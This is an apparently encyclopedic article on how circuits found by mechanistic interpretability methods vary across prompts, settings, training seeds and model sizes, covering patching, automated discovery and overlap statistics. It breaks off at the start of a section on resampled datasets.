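# Circuit instability: how circuits found in neural networks vary across inputs, training seeds and model sizes

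## What a circuit is and how one is found

A circuit is a small part of a neural network that researchers believe performs a particular task. Circuits are studied in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a trained network's outputs by analyzing its internal computation. Most of this work concerns language models, which assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) after a given text. Researchers usually publish a circuit as a diagram of components and the connections between them, and claim that these are sufficient for the task. Circuit instability is the tendency of this diagram to change when the search is repeated with different example sentences, with different settings, or on a model retrained from scratch. How much this matters depends on what a circuit is meant to be, and therefore on how researchers find one.

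### The transformer as a graph

Current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each input token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer holds several attention heads, which move information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and one MLP block (a multi-layer perceptron), which processes each position separately. These components do not overwrite each other's results. Each computes an output from a running total and adds it to that total, which researchers call the residual stream. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, write the update made by layer *i* as

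$$x_{i+1} = x_i + \sum_{h} \Delta_h(x_i) + \Delta_{\text{mlp}}(x_i^{\text{mid}})$$

where $x_i$ is the stream on entering the layer, $\Delta_h$ is the output of head *h*, and $x_i^{\text{mid}}$ is the stream once the heads have added theirs. (The formula leaves out biases and normalisation.)

The stream is a sum, so each component's input is the initial token vectors plus the outputs of all earlier components. In the computation graph, the nodes are components, and each edge is one term of this sum, running from the component that produced it to the component that receives it. Edges are not weights or physical connections, and they join components ten layers apart just as they join those in adjacent layers.

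The graph is large even for a small model. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that much of this literature relies on, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block, for a total of 156 components. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 edges, partly because each head has three separate inputs: the query and key, which determine where it attends, and the value, which determines what it copies. A circuit is a subset of these edges or components that reproduces the model's behaviour on a task when the rest is switched off. Researchers choose how finely to divide the model. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used a head at one token position as their unit, while others use individual neurons.

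### Activation patching on one prompt

The most-studied task is indirect object identification (IOI). For example, the correct completion of "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". To find the components that produce this answer, a researcher pairs this clean prompt with a corrupted one that lacks the information needed to choose between the names. If the second "John" is changed to "Sally", no name occurs twice, and the model assigns "John" and "Mary" about equal probability. The usual measure is the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for "Mary" minus that for "John". Wang and colleagues found that the logit difference in GPT-2 small averages 3.56 over 100,000 clean IOI prompts, and that the correct name scores higher 99.3% of the time.

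Activation patching then takes three runs of the model. The researcher runs it on the clean prompt and then on the corrupted prompt, storing every component's output (its activation) each time. In the third run, the model processes the clean prompt again, but the researcher replaces one component's activation with the stored value from the corrupted run and lets the later layers compute as usual. If the logit difference falls sharply, the component carried information the model needs to produce the answer, whereas if it barely changes, the component seems not to matter. Patching an edge is more selective because only the component at the arrow's end receives the corrupted value, while everything else still receives the clean one.

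The swap can also be reversed by placing clean activations into a corrupted run to see which ones restore the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call this denoising and the first direction noising, and they warn that the two are not symmetric. If either of two heads is enough to produce "Mary", corrupting one at a time changes nothing, so noising misses both, but denoising finds both because restoring either one brings back the answer. If the answer needs both heads, noising one at a time finds them and denoising one at a time does not.

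The choice of corrupted prompt matters as much. Patching can only reveal components that behave differently on the two prompts, so if both prompts call for a name, it misses a head that detects that a name should come next. Heimersheim and Nanda list several corruptions of the IOI sentence and what each one traces. For example, changing which person is the giver traces both the identity and the position of the indirect object, while swapping the order of the two names along with the giver traces only the identity. A circuit is therefore always specific to a contrast between prompts, even when its label mentions only the task.

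### Ablation and faithfulness

Patching single components identifies candidates for the circuit. To test a whole circuit, researchers ablate (switch off) everything outside it at once and check how much of the behaviour remains. Three methods are common. Zero ablation sets an activation to zero, mean ablation sets it to an average over many prompts, and resample ablation sets it to its value on a corrupted prompt. Zero ablation is the crudest, because later components may rely on an activation's usual level, so setting it to zero can break the model for reasons unrelated to the task. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy and instead used averages over sentences with three unrelated names, which remove information about who did what but preserve the grammar.

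With resample ablation the test has a compact form. Let $z_u$ be the output of component *u* in the current run and $z'_u$ its output on the corrupted prompt, and let $i_e$ be 1 if edge *e* is in the circuit and 0 if not. Component *v* then receives

$$\sum_{e=(u,v)} i_e\, z_u + (1-i_e)\, z'_u .$$

Setting every $i_e$ to 1 gives the full model on the clean prompt, and setting every $i_e$ to 0 gives the full model on the corrupted prompt. Faithfulness measures where the circuit's performance falls between these two. Hanna and colleagues define it as $(m-b')/(b-b')$, where *m* is the circuit's score on the task metric, *b* is the full model's score on clean prompts and *b′* is its score on corrupted ones. If the full model had a logit difference of 3.5 on clean prompts and 0 on corrupted ones, a circuit scoring 2.8 would have a faithfulness of 0.8. Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits with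 1 to 2% of the edges and a faithfulness of at least 0.85. Other papers instead compare the full output distributions using the KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

### Two more standard tasks

Most experiments on instability use IOI and two other tasks. One is subject–verb agreement, where the prompt is the start of a sentence, such as "The keys on the cabinet", which needs a plural verb like "are". The corrupted version changes "keys" to "key", which needs a singular verb like "is". The metric measures how strongly the model prefers verbs that agree with the subject over verbs that do not.

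The second, Greater-Than, comes from Hanna, Liu and Variengien's *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023). Its prompt is "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", and any two-digit ending above 32 is correct. The corrupted prompt changes the start year to 1701, so almost every ending is correct. The metric is the total probability of correct endings minus the total probability of incorrect ones. The circuit they found by hand kept 89.5% of the model's score.

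A program generates IOI and Greater-Than prompts by inserting names, nouns or years into fixed sentence patterns called templates. A dataset of a thousand prompts may therefore contain only a few of these patterns.

### From importance to a circuit

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the patching search with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts with the whole graph and works backwards from the output, testing each component's incoming edges one at a time. For each edge, it replaces the activation with the corrupted one and measures how much this increases the KL divergence from the full model's output. If the increase is below a threshold τ, ACDC permanently removes the edge; otherwise it keeps it. Each test runs on the graph left by earlier removals, so the order of the tests can matter. If two edges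 are redundant with each other, ACDC removes the one it tests first and may then have to keep the other. Conmy and colleagues saw the order change their results in one case. On the Greater-Than task, ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges. The algorithm needs at least one run of the model for every edge.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) avoids that cost by estimating all the patching effects together. For an edge from *u* to *v* the estimate is

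$$(z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\, \nabla_v L$$

that is, the change that patching would make to the edge's activation, multiplied by the gradient, the rate at which the loss *L* responds to small changes in *v*'s input. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the score of every edge. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, average the scores over prompt pairs and keep the *k* edges with the largest absolute values. Taking absolute values retains edges that work against the right answer, which are also part of what the model does. As an estimate of true patching effects EAP is rough: on a task of completing Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found that the two sets of scores correlated only weakly (R² of 0.27). It nevertheless matched hand-found circuits better overall than ACDC did.

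EAP takes the gradient only at the clean prompt. If the loss is flat there, an edge gets a score near zero even when fully corrupting it would ruin the answer. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* introduced EAP-IG, which averages the gradient over several blends of the clean and corrupted inputs (five steps were enough) and then picks edges by a greedy search over the scores. EAP-IG did much better on subject–verb agreement, where EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges. On IOI with logit difference, though, circuits from both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits built from true patching scores passed 0.8.

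Edges can also be selected by training a mask for each one, without a separate scoring step. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) give every edge a mask, a number between 0 and 1 that sets the mixture of clean and corrupted activation passing along it. The model's weights stay frozen while gradient descent adjusts the masks to keep the output close to the full model's, with a penalty that favours fewer edges. After training, a cut-off such as 0.5 determines which edges stay in the circuit. Because all the masks train together, the method can account for dependencies between edges, which EAP ignores. On IOI with 30 templates, it needed 2.65 times fewer edges than the next-best method for equal faithfulness. Training also draws random noise for the masks, so two runs on the same model and data may find different circuits.

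*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) describes circuit discovery in general as scoring each edge on each input, averaging the scores over a finite sample of inputs, and selecting edges by a rule that has its own settings. This description fits EAP and EAP-IG best, because ACDC and edge masks judge an edge partly by which other edges are kept. But for all four methods, the resulting circuit depends on the sample and the settings as well as on the model, and with a hard cut-off, a slight change in an edge's score can add it to the circuit or remove it.

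### How "the" circuit for a task came about

Wang and colleagues described their 2022 IOI circuit as 26 attention heads in seven classes. Their account resembles a short algorithm in which some heads detect that John occurs twice, others steer attention away from John, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output. When they mean-ablated the attention heads outside the circuit, the circuit kept 87% of the logit difference. They left every MLP block running in this test, and the model could not do the task at all when they knocked out all the MLP blocks after the first layer.

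Their paper already gave reasons to doubt that a task has exactly one circuit. When they knocked out all the name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They also imagined a model that runs two identical circuits in parallel. Either circuit alone would be faithful, so they added a completeness criterion, which requires the circuit and the model to behave similarly when the same components are removed from both. In the imagined model, only the two circuits together pass. They thus treated a second route to the answer as a missing part of one larger circuit. The IOI circuit failed the hardest version of this test, in which a search for damaging sets of heads produced a gap between the circuit and the model of up to 87% of the original logit difference.

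ACDC built the assumption that a task has one circuit into how circuit-finding methods are evaluated. An automated method needs something to check its output against, and Conmy and colleagues used circuits that earlier researchers had found by hand, which they called canonical. They scored each algorithm by how well it sorted edges into those inside the circuit and those outside it. Syed and colleagues also treated such circuits as ground truth. Conmy and colleagues conceded that this ground truth was not fully reliable, since the people who drew the circuits had probably included unnecessary edges and missed important ones. A published diagram could also be the last of several, because researchers at the time, according to the ACDC paper, repeated the search with slightly different data or a different division of the model until the explanation satisfied them.

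*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) traces the habit of saying "the IOI circuit" to this early work. The underlying assumption is that each function has a unique or nearly unique mechanism, which Chen and colleagues call the Functional Anisotropy Hypothesis. They reject it after finding that one model contains several faithful circuits with little overlap.

### What can vary

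Researchers usually compare two circuits for the same task with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges the circuits share divided by the number found in either. If the circuits differ, the cause may be the search. The researcher may have used different prompts, reworded them or corrupted them differently, or changed the ablation, metric, threshold or discovery method. In all these cases the model's weights are the same in both searches, so the difference cannot mean that the model learned two different things.

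The training seed is the random number that sets a model's initial weights or the order of its training data. Models trained with different seeds end up with different weights, even when their architecture and data are identical. Changing the model's size also changes the nodes and edges of its computation graph.

An extraction run is one execution of a discovery method on one fixed model. It often has its own random seed, which may select the prompts or generate the noise in the edge masks. This seed is separate from the training seed, so ten extraction runs with ten seeds yield ten circuits from a single model and give no evidence about what retraining would produce. Bayat Makou and colleagues, for instance, extracted 75 circuits, with three runs for each of five input conditions in each of five models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The three runs use the same weights, and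 only the comparison between models involves different weights.

Noise in the search also affects comparisons between separately trained models. If two extraction runs on the same model produce circuits that share only half their edges, a similar overlap between the circuits of two models is not evidence that training made them different.

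## How the stability of a circuit is measured

### The Jaccard index

For two circuits with edge sets *A* and *B*, the Jaccard index is

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

The Jaccard index runs from 0 for circuits with no common edge to 1 for identical circuits. Suppose one search keeps edges 1 to 6 and another keeps edges 3 to 8. They share four of the eight edges found in at least one circuit, so the index is 0.5, although two thirds of each circuit also appears in the other. Two circuits of equal size that share a fraction *s* of their edges have an index of $s/(2-s)$, so an index of 0.8 means that they share about 89% of their edges. With more than two circuits, researchers average the index over all pairs.

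A difference in size between two circuits limits how high the index can be. If a 100-edge circuit lies entirely inside a 400-edge one, the index is only 0.25, the same as for two circuits of equal size that share 40% of their edges. Containment, the share of the smaller circuit's edges that are also in the larger, distinguishes these cases, since it is 1 for the first pair and 0.4 for the second. *Circuit Condensation* (2026), which describes a way of training a model further so that fewer edges carry a behaviour, reports both measures across seeds. On IOI, the median index was 0.53 and the median containment was 0.93, so much of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size.

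### How much overlap chance produces

Two random sets of edges also overlap. Take a circuit of *a* edges in a graph of *N* edges and draw *b* edges at random. Each drawn edge has probability *a/N* of belonging to the circuit, so the expected number of shared edges is *ab/N*. If both sets contain the same fraction *p* of the graph, they share on average a fraction *p* of their edges, and the formula above gives

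$$J_{\text{chance}}\approx\frac{p}{2-p}.$$

In GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 edges, the chance level of the index is 0.003 for two circuits of 200 edges each, 0.008 for 500 and 0.18 for 10,000. So an index of 0.2 is about 65 times the chance level for 200-edge circuits but barely above it for 10,000-edge circuits.

Overlap is harder to compare with chance when the circuits differ in size. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) searched for the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small under thousands of combinations of settings and found a mean overlap index of 0.14. Mahale estimates this to be about 45 times chance, using the median circuit size of 200 edges. But more than a quarter of the 7,561 circuits had 10,000 edges, and pairs of circuits that large overlap far more by chance. Averaging the chance level over all the sizes Mahale lists gives roughly 0.02, so the observed overlap is closer to six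 times chance.

Chance levels can also change how models compare. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted the 75 circuits from the openly released Pythia models, using a task that required copying a token from earlier in a random sequence. The input conditions differed in how common the tokens were. For each model, the table gives their average fraction of edges kept and their mean index between circuits from the same condition, and adds the chance level computed from the formula. The last column, $(J-J_{\text{chance}})/(1-J_{\text{chance}})$, is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the circuits achieve.

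| Model | Edges kept | Jaccard index | Chance level | Multiple of chance | Corrected index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 30.9% | 0.795 | 0.183 | 4.4 | 0.75 |
| Pythia-160m | 12.3% | 0.589 | 0.066 | 9.0 | 0.56 |
| Pythia-410m | 4.4% | 0.446 | 0.022 | 20 | 0.43 |
| Pythia-1b | 9.1% | 0.478 | 0.048 | 10 | 0.45 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 2.8% | 0.385 | 0.014 | 27 | 0.38 |

The smallest model has the most stable circuits by the raw index, and the largest model has the least stable. Expressing the index as a multiple of chance reverses this order. The multiple is also distorted, however, because the index cannot exceed 1. The highest possible multiple for Pythia-70m is 5.5, so its 4.4 is already near the maximum. The corrected index restores the original order. In *Circuit Condensation*, an index of 0.53 on IOI is 205 times chance, while a higher index of 0.68 on an agreement task is only 59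 times chance.

For short lists of components, it is possible to calculate exactly how surprising an overlap is. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) compares lists of the ten most important attention heads. If a model has *k* heads and each list holds *n* of them, the probability that two random lists share exactly *x* heads is

$$P(X=x)=\binom{n}{x}\binom{k-n}{n-x}\Big/\binom{k}{n}.$$

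GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so two random lists of ten share 0.7 heads on average. Two lists of ten that share five heads have a Jaccard index of only 0.33, but only about one in 9,000 pairs of random lists would share five or more.

Beating chance is easy, however, because the formula treats every edge in the graph as equally likely to be chosen. When Méloux and colleagues extracted 330 circuits for the Greater-Than task from GPT-2 small under varied settings, only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared in any of them. Two random circuits of 100 edges have an expected index of 0.0015 if their edges are drawn from the whole graph, but 0.12 if they are drawn from those 464. A large multiple of chance may therefore mean only that both searches excluded the same useless edges.

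### Resampling and spread

Researchers would ideally measure how much a circuit depends on the particular prompts in a dataset by collecting many new datasets. The bootstrap simulates this using only the existing dataset. It draws prompts at random, putting each one back before the next draw, until the new dataset is as large as the original. Some prompts then appear several times, and about 37% do not appear at all. Méloux and colleagues made 100 such datasets, reran the whole search on each and compared the resulting circuits in pairs. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the mean index over at least 100 resamples is above 0.8. This threshold does not account for circuit size.

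A bootstrap only resamples the prompts in the original dataset. If those prompts all come from three templates, the result doesn't show how a fourth template would affect the circuit. The number of circuits also matters. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit discovery, reports the mean index over three resamples of the data, which yield three pairs of circuits. A hundred circuits yield 4,950 pairs, but these provide much less information than 4,950 independent measurements because each circuit appears in 99 pairs. Mahale therefore resamples whole analyses, rather than pairs, to compute confidence intervals.

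Méloux and colleagues also report the coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation divided by the absolute value of the mean, because sets of values with similar means can vary by very different amounts. In Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, bootstrapped circuits had a mean index of 0.42 and a CV of 0.18 on Greater-Than, compared with a mean of 0.39 and a CV of 0.85 on IOI. Most pairs of circuits overlapped to a similar, moderate degree on Greater-Than, while some pairs on IOI were far more alike than others. A CV as high as the one on IOI can arise when the search switches between a few distinct circuits, or when a few borderline edges make up much of a very small circuit.

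The coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation divided by the mean, is useful for comparing quantities on different scales, such as the importance scores of two edges, but it becomes misleading when the mean is close to zero. With reworded IOI prompts, circuits from GPT-2 small disagreed with the full model on about 1% of inputs, with a CV of 0.40. Bootstrapped circuits for subject–verb agreement in Llama-3.2-1B disagreed with the full model on 80% of inputs, with a CV of 0.04. The GPT-2 circuits look ten times as variable by CV, but their standard deviation was smaller, at about 0.005 compared with 0.03 for the Llama circuits.

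Random circuits with the same number of edges are another baseline. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared each circuit they discovered with 100 random ones, and every discovered circuit performed better than all 100. They did not require the random edges to connect, so many of the random circuits probably had no complete path from the input to the output, which makes them easy to outperform.

Discovered circuits have to be compared with random circuits of closely matching size. Mahale summarized each circuit by which layers dominate and how large it is, then counted how often two analyses led to different summaries. With all sizes pooled, the summaries differed in 73% of pairs of discovered circuits and 68% of pairs of random ones, so the discovered circuits seemed less stable. Among circuits of equal size, the figures were 27% and 42%, which reversed the conclusion. Pooling made random circuits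 look stable because a random set of 1,000 or more edges touches all 156 components of GPT-2 small, so large random circuits all receive the same summary.

### Comparing what circuits do

Edge overlap does not measure whether two circuits behave alike. The simplest measure of behaviour is circuit error, the fraction of prompts on which the circuit's top prediction differs from the full model's. A prompt that the circuit gets right and the model gets wrong therefore counts as an error.

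Circuit error ignores how confident the predictions are. If the model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.9 and "John" 0.1, and the circuit gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the error is zero because both prefer "Mary". The KL divergence does register the difference. It sums over the possible next tokens:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_t P(t)\log\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

where *P* is the model's distribution and *Q* the circuit's. In the example it is 0.23 with natural logarithms, and it would be 0 if the distributions were identical.

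Both measures are averages over prompts, and two circuits with the same average may fail on different prompts. A direct comparison counts how often both are right or both are wrong, but accurate circuits agree often even when their errors are unrelated. If each is right on 90% of prompts, for example, they agree on 82%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this in the same way as the last column of the table above, by subtracting the agreement expected by chance and dividing by the largest possible improvement over it. The circuits in Mahale's study agreed on 60% of prompts, but kappa was only 0.015. Mahale concludes that they are not functionally interchangeable. The low kappa does show that their errors fell on different prompts, but not whether they reached their correct answers in the same way.

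The correction also matters for circuits that perform well. In Pythia models with at least 160 million parameters, Bayat Makou and colleagues found that pairs of circuits agreed on 78 to 93% of examples. The circuits' average accuracy in those models was 86 to 96%. Circuits that accurate would agree on roughly 76 to 92% of examples even if their errors were unrelated, so the raw agreement adds little to what the accuracies already imply.

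Researchers use a transfer test to check whether a circuit found on one set of inputs also works on another. They keep the edges found on set *A*, ablate everything else, and measure performance on held-out prompts from set *B*. They need to compare the result with the full model's score on *B*, in case *B* is harder, and with the score on *B* of a circuit found on *B*. With several sets of inputs, the scores form a matrix with a row for each circuit and a column for each test set. If the circuits are specialised, the highest scores should be on the diagonal, where each circuit is tested on the kind of input it was found on.

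Transfer also depends on circuit size. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits found on rarer tokens scored 92.1% on common ones, while circuits found on common tokens scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to the larger size of the circuits for rarer tokens. A test that finds no difference may also have missed a small one. Their test had an 80% chance of detecting a circuit's advantage on its own inputs only if that advantage was at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model.

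### When overlap and behaviour come apart

Two circuits can share few edges and still behave alike if the model has redundant routes to the answer. For example, two heads might each be able to copy "Mary" to the output. If one search keeps only the first head and another keeps only the second, the circuits share no edges in that part of the computation, but both produce "Mary".

Conversely, two circuits can share most of their edges and perform very differently. If a circuit consists of 20 edges in a row and another search finds all but the last, the index is 0.95, but nothing reaches the output through the second circuit. Hanna and colleagues found that the smallest EAP circuit containing at least 90% of the components in the hand-found IOI circuit had a faithfulness of 0%. On Greater-Than, the corresponding circuit reached 51%. Circuits that share components may still have the wrong edges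 between them, but edge overlap can also be misleading. On subject–verb agreement, at about 250 edges, EAP's unfaithful circuit shared more edges with the circuit from true patching scores than the faithful EAP-IG circuit did.

### Edge-level and source-level evaluation

To test a circuit's behaviour, researchers must decide which edges in the model to leave active. In edge-level evaluation, only the edges in the circuit stay active, and every other edge carries its corrupted value. In source-level evaluation, a component with at least one outgoing edge in the circuit keeps all its outgoing edges active.

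An example graph has three components, A, B and C, an output O, and six edges: A→B, A→C, A→O, B→C, B→O and C→O. A search returns the circuit {A→B, B→O}. Edge-level evaluation keeps these two edges and corrupts the other four. Source-level evaluation keeps every edge that leaves a component with at least one outgoing edge in the circuit. Both A and B have one, so it keeps five edges and corrupts only C→O. If the model's answer also depends on A→O, which the search missed, the circuit fails at the edge level but may pass at the source level.

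Source-level evaluation can also hide differences between circuits. Suppose another search returns {A→C, B→O}. This circuit and the earlier one share one of their three distinct edges, an index of 0.33, but both have A and B as source components. The same five edges stay active, so the two circuits get identical scores on every prompt and would look interchangeable in a transfer test at this level, whatever the model does. Bayat Makou and colleagues, who introduced these names, found that source-level evaluation raised accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points.

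### Comparing importance scores

Much of the apparent instability of a circuit may come from the cut-off that turns scores into a yes-or-no decision for each edge. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, avoids the cut-off by comparing the scores themselves. Sun defines a task as a probability distribution over inputs and correct outputs, and divides it into subtasks. Addition problems, for example, can form subtasks according to the number of digits in each operand. For a subtask *s* with distribution $\mathcal{D}_s$, the soft circuit gives every edge *e* the score

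$$c_s(e)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}_s}\big[L(M_{\{e\}}(x),y)-L(M(x),y)\big]$$

where *M* is the model, $M_{\{e\}}$ is the model with edge *e* ablated, and *L* is the performance metric. The score is the average change in the metric when that edge alone is missing.

A function *K* then measures the similarity of two soft circuits. Sun uses Spearman's ρ, which ranks the edges by score in each circuit and correlates the ranks, giving 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. Two soft circuits are α-equivalent if $K(c_s,c_{s'})\ge\alpha$. A model is ε-circuit stable on a task if

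$$\inf_{S\in\mathcal{P}}\ \mathbb{E}_{s,s'\sim S}\big[K(c_s,c_{s'})\big]>\varepsilon .$$

Here $\mathcal{P}$ is a collection of ways to divide the task, and *S* is one of them. For each division, the formula averages the similarity of two randomly drawn subtasks, with common subtasks counting for more. The infimum takes the lowest of these averages, so a high score requires the model to be consistent under every division.

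Suppose four edges score 0.50, 0.30, 0.29 and 0.01 on one subtask and 0.48, 0.29, 0.30 and 0.02 on another. Keeping the top two edges for each subtask gives circuits with a Jaccard index of 0.33, because the second and third edges have swapped ranks. Spearman's ρ across all four edges is 0.8, which better reflects how little the scores have changed.

The definitions have two awkward consequences. The two subtasks are drawn independently, so they may be the same, and a soft circuit compared with itself scores 1. With five equally common subtasks, such comparisons make up a fifth of those averaged. Also, α-equivalence is not an equivalence relation, because one soft circuit can be α-equivalent to two others that are not α-equivalent to each other.

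Spearman's ρ also gives every edge the same weight. Gemma-2-2b, one of the models in Sun's case studies of arithmetic and reasoning tasks, has more than 79,000 edges. If most of them hardly affect the answer, the correlation mostly reflects how those edges rank against each other. The Jaccard index has a related weakness, since losing a vital edge lowers it no more than losing a marginal one. Méloux and colleagues note that a weighted measure might reveal a stable core inside a changing periphery.

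Sun acknowledges that two different soft circuits may carry out the same algorithm, but still counts this as instability. Sun argues that a model that has learned the same procedure twice is needlessly complex, and that simpler models tend to generalise better. This is a reason to prefer one model over another, but it does not show that a difference between soft circuits is evidence of different algorithms.

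### Matching components across models

All these comparisons of edges and scores assume that an edge in one circuit has an identifiable counterpart in the other. Within one model it does, because "head 3 in layer 5 to head 7 in layer 9" always refers to the same weights. But head numbers are arbitrary across separately trained models. A layer adds the outputs of its heads, so swapping two heads along with their weights doesn't change the model's function. The same kind of head may therefore be head 3 in a model trained from one seed and head 11 in a model trained from another.

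Randomly reordering the 12 heads in each layer of GPT-2 small wouldn't change the function it computes, but an edge between heads in different layers would have only a 1 in 144 chance of keeping its label. Most of the circuit's head-to-head edges would appear to have changed, severely reducing edge overlap. MLP blocks are less of a problem because each layer has only one, although training could still move a step of the computation to a different layer.

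Matching components by behaviour avoids the labels. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, use each head's attention pattern, a matrix of how strongly every token position attends to every earlier one. Its rows and columns are positions in the prompt, so they mean the same thing in every model. For head *i* in one of *N* trained models, *m*, the stability score is

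$$S_i^{(m)}=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n\ne m}\ \max_j\ \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\cos\big(A_i^{m}(p),A_j^{n}(p)\big)$$

where $A_i^m(p)$ is the head's attention pattern on prompt *p*, written out as one long vector, and *P* is a fixed set of prompts. The calculation starts with the cosine similarity between head *i* and a head *j* in the same layer of another model, where 1 means the patterns are proportional. It averages this over the prompts, takes the best match among the heads in that layer, and then averages over the other models. A variant allows matches from any layer.

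Taking the best match for each head biases scores upward, and having more candidates raises them further, as Bali and colleagues point out for the variant that searches every layer. A head with a common pattern is also easy to match, so they separately measure how much each head resembles the others in its own layer. Two heads with the same attention pattern may still contribute different things to the output, because the pattern records which positions a head attends to but not what it copies from them. Each head is matched independently, so two heads in one model can have the same partner in another. Comparing the edges between heads with the Jaccard index would require a one-to-one pairing.

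## Drawing new examples of the same task

The mildest test of a circuit's stability is to repeat the search with new examples of the same task. Only the names, nouns or years in the prompts change, while the model, templates, corruption and search settings stay the same. If the circuit is specific to the task rather than to the examples, the search should find it again. Whether it does depends on how much each edge's importance varies between prompts, how many prompts the search averages over, and how it selects edges from those averages.

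### Circuit discovery as estimation

Méloux and colleagues treat circuit discovery as a problem in statistics: a researcher wants to know something about all possible prompts for a task but has only a finite sample of them. The search begins by scoring each edge on each prompt. Let $Y(x,m)$ be the model's result on the task metric when the prompt is *x* and edge *e* carries the activation *m*, and let $M_e(x)$ be the activation that the edge normally carries on *x*. If *x′* is the corrupted prompt, the score is

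$$S(e,x,x')=Y\big(x,M_e(x')\big)-Y\big(x,M_e(x)\big).$$

When a researcher patches a single edge, the metric changes by an amount that statisticians call an indirect effect, because it is the part of the prompt's influence on the output that passes through one intermediate variable. Its exact value for one pair of prompts can be computed by running the model.

A claim about a task covers more than one pair, however. The quantity of interest is the mean score over the whole distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of clean and corrupted prompts,

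$$\mu_e=\mathbb{E}_{(x,x')\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[S(e,x,x')\big],$$

and since nobody can run every possible prompt, the search estimates it with the average over *n* pairs:

$$\hat S(e)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}S(e,x_i,x'_i).$$

A selection rule $\mathcal{A}$ with settings Λ then converts the averages into a circuit,

$$C=\mathcal{A}\big(\{\hat S(e)\},\Lambda\big).$$

For example, the rule might keep the *k* edges with the largest absolute averages, where *k* is one of the settings. EAP and EAP-IG also use gradients to estimate the exact score *S*, which adds approximation error to the sampling error.

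These formulas show two reasons why a circuit might change with the data. Changing the mix of prompts changes $\mathcal{D}$ and therefore $\mu_e$, so a different circuit may be correct for the new distribution. If the new prompts are drawn from the same $\mathcal{D}$, $\mu_e$ does not change, and any difference between the two circuits is estimation error.

### How much scores vary between prompts

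To see how large this error might be, Méloux and colleagues computed exact scores for every edge of GPT-2 small on individual IOI and Greater-Than prompts. By their count, this takes two runs of the model per edge, or about 65,000 runs per prompt, so they did it for only one small model. Across prompts from the same task, the standard deviation of an edge's score was typically about half its mean. So an edge with an average effect of 1 on the metric would often have an effect of 0.5 or 1.5 on a particular prompt.

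EAP's estimates varied more relative to their mean than the exact scores did, with a standard deviation that often exceeded the mean. The estimates were generally smaller than the exact scores and less spread out, but the mean shrank proportionally more than the spread. Méloux and colleagues attribute the higher relative variation to noise from the gradient approximation. This is plausible, but a mean that is too close to zero also inflates relative variation, and EAP is known to underestimate edges where the gradient is flat.

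An average can be reliable even when scores vary widely between prompts. If scores on separate prompts have standard deviation σ, the average over *n* independent prompts has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. For an edge whose standard deviation is half its mean, that is 5% of the mean with 100 prompts and 1.6% with 1,000; for an edge whose standard deviation equals its mean, it is 10% and 3.2%. A dataset of ordinary size is therefore enough to estimate each edge's average importance fairly well, but problems arise when the search has to choose which edges to keep.

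### How a cut-off magnifies small errors

Suppose a search keeps every edge with an average score above 0.10, and every edge's score has a standard deviation of 0.10 across prompts. Ten edges have a true mean of 0.20, ten have 0.105 and ten have 0.095; all others are near zero. With 100 prompts, the standard error of each average is 0.01. The ten strong edges always pass. If the errors follow a normal distribution, an edge at 0.105 passes 69% of the time and an edge at 0.095 passes 31% of the time. Two searches on separate datasets will then share about 16 of the 24 edges that either finds, for a Jaccard index of about 0.65. Yet this disagreement comes from errors of only about 0.01, and the choice of which of the twenty borderline edges to include hardly affects the model's behaviour.

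In this example, increasing the number of prompts to 1,000 raises the index to about 0.90, and 10,000 prompts bring it to practically 1. But the improvement depends on how far the borderline edges' true means are from the cut-off. If those means were 0.1005 and 0.0995, it would take 100 times as many prompts to separate the edges equally well. A graph with tens of thousands of edges and no natural break in the scores will usually have some edges this close to any cut-off.

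Two features of real selection rules can make circuits even less stable. If a rule keeps a fixed number of edges, an edge that moves into the circuit displaces another, even if the other edge's score hasn't changed. Searches also usually prune dead ends. If a circuit contains the path A→B→C→output and the edge B→C falls just below the cut-off, pruning also removes A→B because it no longer leads anywhere.

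### A hundred resampled datasets

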